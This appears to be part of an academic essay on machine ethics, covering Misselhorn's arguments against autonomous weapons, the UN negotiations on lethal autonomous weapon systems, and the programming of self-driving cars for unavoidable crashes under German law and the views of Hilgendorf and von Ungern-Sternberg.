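Suppose soldiers taking a town would kill thirty civilians, and Arkin's machines would kill ten. Misselhorn and Sparrow both think autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they followed the rules better than humans. They therefore seem committed to accepting twenty more civilian deaths so that humans make the decisions.

Misselhorn does not answer this directly. She mentions that autonomous weapons might make it easier to decide to go to war, and a comparison of two battles leaves out the deaths in wars that would otherwise not have happened. Kunkel adds that a faulty machine can repeat the same mistake very quickly. She also argues that machines could make a lasting peace less likely even if they did less harm during the war, because reconciliation is harder when nobody can reconstruct who was responsible for a mistake. These are good reasons to doubt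 Arkin's prediction, but they are empirical, and someone with evidence that the machines saved lives overall could reasonably set them aside.

The best answer is probably to keep Arkin's module but take away its power to start an attack. A human would decide whether to fire, and the module could block attacks that appeared to break the rules. This might prevent many of the atrocities that worry Arkin, while a human would still make every decision to kill. The weapon would lose some of its advantages, particularly speed. A mistaken veto could also get people killed, for example if it stopped the patrol from defending the village, so Arkin's rule that two people can override the module would still be useful.

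A veto is a decision about life and death, so the second guideline, read literally, forbids it. As with the late emergency call in elder care, the guideline makes more sense as a rule about decisions to kill.

### The UN talks

States have been negotiating over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their group of governmental experts had the task of formulating elements of an agreement without settling whether it would be legally binding.

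The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 comes fairly close to the third guideline. It provides that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It also calls for a responsible chain of human command, interfaces that people can understand, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These provisions would address several of Misselhorn's worries about the operator with the button, though many say only what states "should" do.

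The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the report defines such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out there that this definition could cover a loose network of sensors, software and weapons whose parts change roles during an operation. It may then be hard to say which component made a decision, let alone which human should have made it.

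The group's Dutch chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. The chair lists a requirement of control and human judgement among the agreed elements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

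Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats at the November review conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations.

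Even a binding version of the December draft would not have met Misselhorn's main demand. Under the draft, human judgement and control serve to ensure that the weapons comply with international law. If a machine complied reliably, the human would have less to do. Misselhorn wants a human to decide even when the killing is lawful, because nobody is obliged to carry it out. The draft would limit where and for how long the weapons could operate and which types of target they could attack. It would also restrict them to "military objects", which might rule out hunting individual people. But a commander could still send a missile like the Harpy to look for radar stations within those limits, and no human would have to decide whether to kill the crew.

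## Self-driving cars: programming who is hit in an unavoidable crash

A self-driving car is not built to kill, but it may get into a situation where it will kill somebody whatever it does. In her 2022 chapter, Misselhorn describes a car that cannot stop in time and can only run into one of two groups. The first group is two elderly women, two elderly men and a dog. The car would kill the women and severely injure the men and the dog. The second group is a young woman with a little boy and a little girl. The car would kill one child and severely injure the woman and the other child.

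A program could use a cost function to choose between the groups. This formula gives each possible outcome a number, and the program picks the outcome with the lowest total. Misselhorn gives no figures, so these are only an illustration: a severe injury counts as 3, an adult's death counts as 10, and the dog is left out.

| The car hits | Harm | Total if a child's death costs 10 | Total if a child's death costs 25 |
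|---|---|---|---|
| The elderly group | two deaths, two severe injuries | 26 | 26 |
| The woman and children | one death, two severe injuries | 16 | 31 |

If all deaths have the same weight, the car hits the woman and children. If a child's death has a weight of 25, it hits the elderly group. The injuries cancel out because there are two on each side, so the choice depends on the weight of a child's death. It flips at 20, where one child's death has as much weight as the deaths of both elderly women. Misselhorn asks whether other facts matter too, such as whether the woman and children were crossing against a red light, or whether the first group included a young doctor who might save many lives. Each of these facts would also need a weight.

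### The analogy with targeting

In her 2019 paper, Misselhorn compares programming a car to optimise the outcome of crashes with the way an autonomous weapon selects its targets. The programmer has to decide in advance whom the car may hit, and the car would then deliberately injure or kill these people. She infers that this presupposes a moral duty to harm innocent people whenever doing so prevents something worse.

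Misselhorn presumably demands a duty here, and not just a permission, because of her argument about war that a permission to kill leaves open a decision which a human has to make. In a crash, no one has time to make that decision. Her later chapter supports this reading. Laws on abortion or assisted dying limit what people may choose but leave the choice to them, and she doubts whether machines should have such latitude.

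But a legislature can also choose among several permissible rules. No parliament has a duty to set a speed limit of exactly 50 kilometres per hour, but drivers must obey the limit once it exists. If minimising deaths were permissible, a parliament could require it, and humans would have made that decision and could answer for it. Misselhorn therefore needs the further claim that no law may authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people.

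Misselhorn cites a 2006 ruling in which the German Constitutional Court struck down a provision that would have let the armed forces shoot down a passenger plane that terrorists had hijacked to use as a weapon. The court held that shooting down the plane would violate the passengers' dignity, because the state would be treating them as objects by killing them to save others. Misselhorn concludes that the ruling conflicts, at least at first sight, with any duty to minimise harm by deliberately killing innocent people.

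### Graded wrong

In *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf (2017) tries to keep the principle behind the ruling while still taking the number of lives into account. He agrees that killing an innocent person is unlawful even if it saves 100,000 others. But he thinks there are degrees of wrong, and that the law should require anyone who has to choose between wrongs to take as few lives as possible.

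In Hilgendorf's example, three children run in front of a car. If the car drives straight on, it hits all three; if it steers right, two; and if it steers left, one. Hilgendorf thinks it has to steer left. He argues that steering right on the ground that nobody may count human lives would be absurd, and that it would also treat the additional child's life as negligible, which hardly respects the individual.

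This duty is narrower than the one Misselhorn describes, because it holds only among people already in the same danger. Suppose the car is heading for three badly injured people on the road and can miss them only by hitting someone at the roadside. Hilgendorf would not let it swerve, since that would redistribute the chances of survival. Applying his view to Misselhorn's two groups would require knowing whether one group was already in the car's path.

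Misselhorn answers that the victims would keep a right to defend themselves, because killing them remains wrong. Hilgendorf accepts this. If the pilot of a crashing plane steers away from a city towards a few farmhouses, he is doing his duty, but the people in the farmhouses may shoot the plane down. So one person has a duty to do something that another has a right to prevent. Misselhorn thinks this is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral duties are unconditional and universal.

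This answer is not very convincing. A guard in a prisoner-of-war camp has a duty to prevent escapes, yet the prisoners do nothing wrong by attempting them. Hilgendorf's duty also has a familiar structure. Nobody should break a promise, but someone who is going to break one anyway should at least give warning. Similarly, nobody may kill innocent people, but someone who will do so anyway should kill as few as possible.

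A better objection is that programmers, unlike the pilot, do not decide under extreme pressure. Hilgendorf explains that criminal law can excuse a person who makes a tragic decision under such pressure, even though the act remains unlawful. A programmer may write a crash rule years before the accident. Misselhorn similarly worries in her 2022 chapter that moral machines force us to take a stance on cases that nobody previously had to decide, and that we may incur guilt by deliberately approving harm to certain people.

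### Leaving it to chance

Some people would let the car pick at random to avoid choosing who is hit. Misselhorn objects that one option may well be morally better in the particular situation, even if nobody can turn that judgment into a general rule. A program that draws lots over people's lives also seems to her to express an attitude that fails to respect their unique value and dignity.

The legal scholar Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, takes the opposite view of what equal value requires. If the car will kill one of two people, she wants a random generator to decide which, because this gives both the same risk. She compares it with the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War.

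Hilgendorf finds random choice unconvincing, though perhaps defensible. Chance might select the option that kills all three children, and somebody would have to explain this to the parents. People also remain responsible for the decision to rely on chance. The objection about the three children does not affect von Ungern-Sternberg's proposal, however, because a program could choose randomly only between options that would kill the same number of people.

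Misselhorn's objection about dignity is also open to doubt, because drawing lots can be a way of refusing to rank people. Her other objection is hard to reconcile with what she says about law. She allows that an individual might decide to save a child instead of an elderly person, but she thinks it would seem to be age discrimination if politicians required every car to sacrifice the elderly. So even if saving the child were better in a particular case, a car could not follow a general rule to do so without discriminating.

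Together, her objections leave no acceptable program for such a case. This fits her view that some dilemmas have no definitive solution and that machines should not decide them. But the car will still hit somebody, and she does not explain in either the 2019 paper or the 2022 chapter what it should do.

### What the German rules allow

In 2017, a commission of fourteen experts appointed by the German government published ethical rules for automated driving. The ninth rule strictly forbids distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. The eighth rule, which is close to Misselhorn's position, holds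 that decisions in genuine dilemmas between one life and another cannot be programmed in a way that is ethically beyond doubt.

Von Ungern-Sternberg calls the commission's findings on numbers "rather cryptic". On her reading, it condemned sacrificing one person to save several others but accepted reducing the death toll among people already in imminent danger. That position would be close to Hilgendorf's.

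Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, explains in TUM's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies* why he sees no conflict with the 2006 ruling. He says the hijacked plane contains real, identifiable people, whereas programmers reduce casualties in general without knowing who the victims will be. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the law that the court struck down was also general, and legislators did not know who would be on the plane. Once a crash is unavoidable, the people in front of the car are as real as those on the plane.

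Germany's law on autonomous driving, which came into force in July 2021, is less explicit about numbers. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one thing or another, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

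The version of the cost function that assigns 25 to a child's death would therefore be illegal in Germany. It is less clear whether the version that assigns the same number to every death would be legal. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, and the general requirement to reduce harm seems to support counting them. But the section does not expressly permit a car to kill one person to save two, and a court would have to reconcile any such reading with the 2006 ruling.

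The Act also requires "technical supervision" by a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre. This person can help when a car gets stuck behind a badly parked van, but not in a crash that is over in a second. So if anyone takes substantial responsibility for the choice of victim, it has to be the people who wrote, approved or required the program.

### Moral decisions in technical settings

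A ban on using personal characteristics is also harder to apply than it sounds. Von Ungern-Sternberg quotes figures that put a 70-year-old driver's risk of dying in a two-car collision at three times that of a 20-year-old. Suppose a self-driving car must hit one of them, and the risk of death is 30% for the older driver and 10% for the younger. A car programmed to minimize expected harm would hit the younger driver. Age determines the result even though the car values both lives equally, and it is unclear whether this counts as weighing lives by a personal characteristic.

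Misselhorn's warning about moral decisions hidden in technical parameters applies to crash programming, including settings that put passengers first. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to choose such settings. Von Ungern-Sternberg reports surveys in which people generally approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but prefer to buy cars that protect them. She wants binding rules because no manufacturer has an incentive to build cars that would sacrifice their passengers if its competitors do not.

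Lütge suggests that a neutral body should keep a catalogue of standard scenarios and test cars against it before they go on sale. Such tests could show how a car distributes risk even if its code remained a trade secret, but they would miss situations nobody had thought to include.

### How far cars resemble weapons

Misselhorn says that a self-driving car would injure people *vorsätzlich*, which in German law covers consequences that someone foresees and accepts as well as those they aim at. She may be right in this sense, but many philosophers think it matters morally whether a death is the aim of an action or a side effect. A pedestrian's death would be a side effect here, because the car still works as intended if she jumps clear at the last moment, whereas a weapon that misses its target has failed.

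Programmers also rarely know what will happen. Schäffner (2024), in *Unfallalgorithmen*, treats crash programs as a problem of distributing risk. This brings the dilemmas closer to ordinary driving, where a car overtaking a cyclist has to divide the available room between her and an oncoming lorry. Each choice of position shifts a little risk from one person to another, and it would be strange to call this targeting. But the risks can rise by small steps until the car is almost certain to kill someone, and there is no obvious point at which distributing risk becomes choosing a victim.

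The numbers are also hard to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50% chance of very serious injury, such as brain damage, is worse than a 10% chance of killing somebody. With the harm values used above, the first comes to 1.5 and the second to 1, so the car would take the 10% chance of killing somebody. Someone who thinks brain damage is less bad, or death much worse, will get a different answer.

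Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that the law already distributes risks of death in advance without violating anyone's dignity. Compulsory vaccination kills a very small number of people, and waiting lists determine who gets a donor organ. Neither case quite matches a crash. Nobody selects the people who die from a vaccine, and a patient who gets no organ dies of an illness, whereas the car kills the person it steers into.

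Misselhorn also reports an argument by the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that programming cars to minimise deaths respects everyone's interests, because it lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be. She objects that this argument cannot by itself override a strict moral prohibition, which seems right. But it does show how these cars differ from weapons, since a pedestrian killed under the rule may have been safer because of it until then, whereas an enemy soldier gets no such benefit from the weapon used against him.

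If a crash program really did select people to kill, it would in one respect be harder to justify than a weapon that attacked only soldiers. Just war theory regards enemy combatants as legitimate targets, but nobody on a road is a legitimate target.

### Cars without moral agency

One can also resist the analogy by denying that the car decides anything. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues argue that machines do not understand the symbols they process and therefore cannot make ethical decisions. They imagine a coffee machine that chooses whom to serve and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no opinions about age or sex, but its designers still have to stop it from discriminating. They think engineers should likewise build cars that do as little harm as possible, without trying to make them moral agents.

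A car can respect everyone's claim to safety at once in normal traffic, but not in an unavoidable crash. Evans and colleagues accept that designers then need rules for deciding between the claims. One rule they mention always puts the safety of child pedestrians before that of passengers. Because this rule depends on age, it raises the problem of personal characteristics again, even with no moral agent involved.

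Their view would make it easier to see that humans are responsible, because it assigns all the moral reasoning to humans. The second guideline still applies, since it covers artificial systems whether or not they are moral agents. Misselhorn could also reply that her functional agents need no real understanding, so the dispute is partly about what to call a decision.

### What a ban might cost

Misselhorn is more cautious in her verdict on self-driving cars than on weapons. She singles out killer robots for criticism, while she writes that autonomous driving "should also be considered carefully" and does not call for a ban. She thinks the dilemmas of unavoidable crashes might become a serious obstacle to fully autonomous driving if they have no morally acceptable solution. In her view, robots should not be allowed to kill as long as the controversy continues.

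The caution is sensible, because keeping these cars off the road could lead to more deaths. Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, reports in analyses of its own safety record that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is strong evidence that driverless cars can prevent injuries, at least where Waymo operates. It doesn't show how the cars behave in a dilemma, because a count of crashes doesn't record whether a car could have hit somebody else instead. Cars with very different crash programs, or none, could also have few crashes, since a car can avoid most accidents by monitoring the road, keeping its distance and braking early. Waymo's record therefore supports allowing driverless cars on the road, but it doesn't justify programming them to rank potential victims.

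In the introduction to her 2018 book, Misselhorn responds to the common criticism that these dilemmas are too rare to matter. She argues that ethics frequently deals with improbable cases. People long considered a nuclear disaster unlikely, but it is still central to the debate about nuclear power. She also mentions a 1992 case in Erlangen, where doctors treated a brain-dead pregnant woman for several weeks so that her child could be born. Such cases test principles that nobody would question in ordinary life.

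That is a good reason to think about dilemmas, but not enough reason to give up the technology. A nuclear disaster matters despite being improbable partly because it could harm so many people, whereas a crash dilemma usually involves only a few. The people whom safer cars would save from ordinary accidents also have a claim to protection.

A legislature could allow self-driving cars but forbid them to choose between victims. When a crash is unavoidable, they would have to brake as hard as possible and stay in their lane. Lütge recommends simply braking when the alternative is to drive the passenger off a cliff, and von Ungern-Sternberg notes that confining cars to their lane would make crashes more predictable for everyone else. This rule would probably preserve most of the safety gains, but in Hilgendorf's example the car would hit all three children. If the law let it steer towards the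 smallest number of people already in its path, two of the children would be unharmed, but the car would have made the kind of decision that the second guideline forbids.
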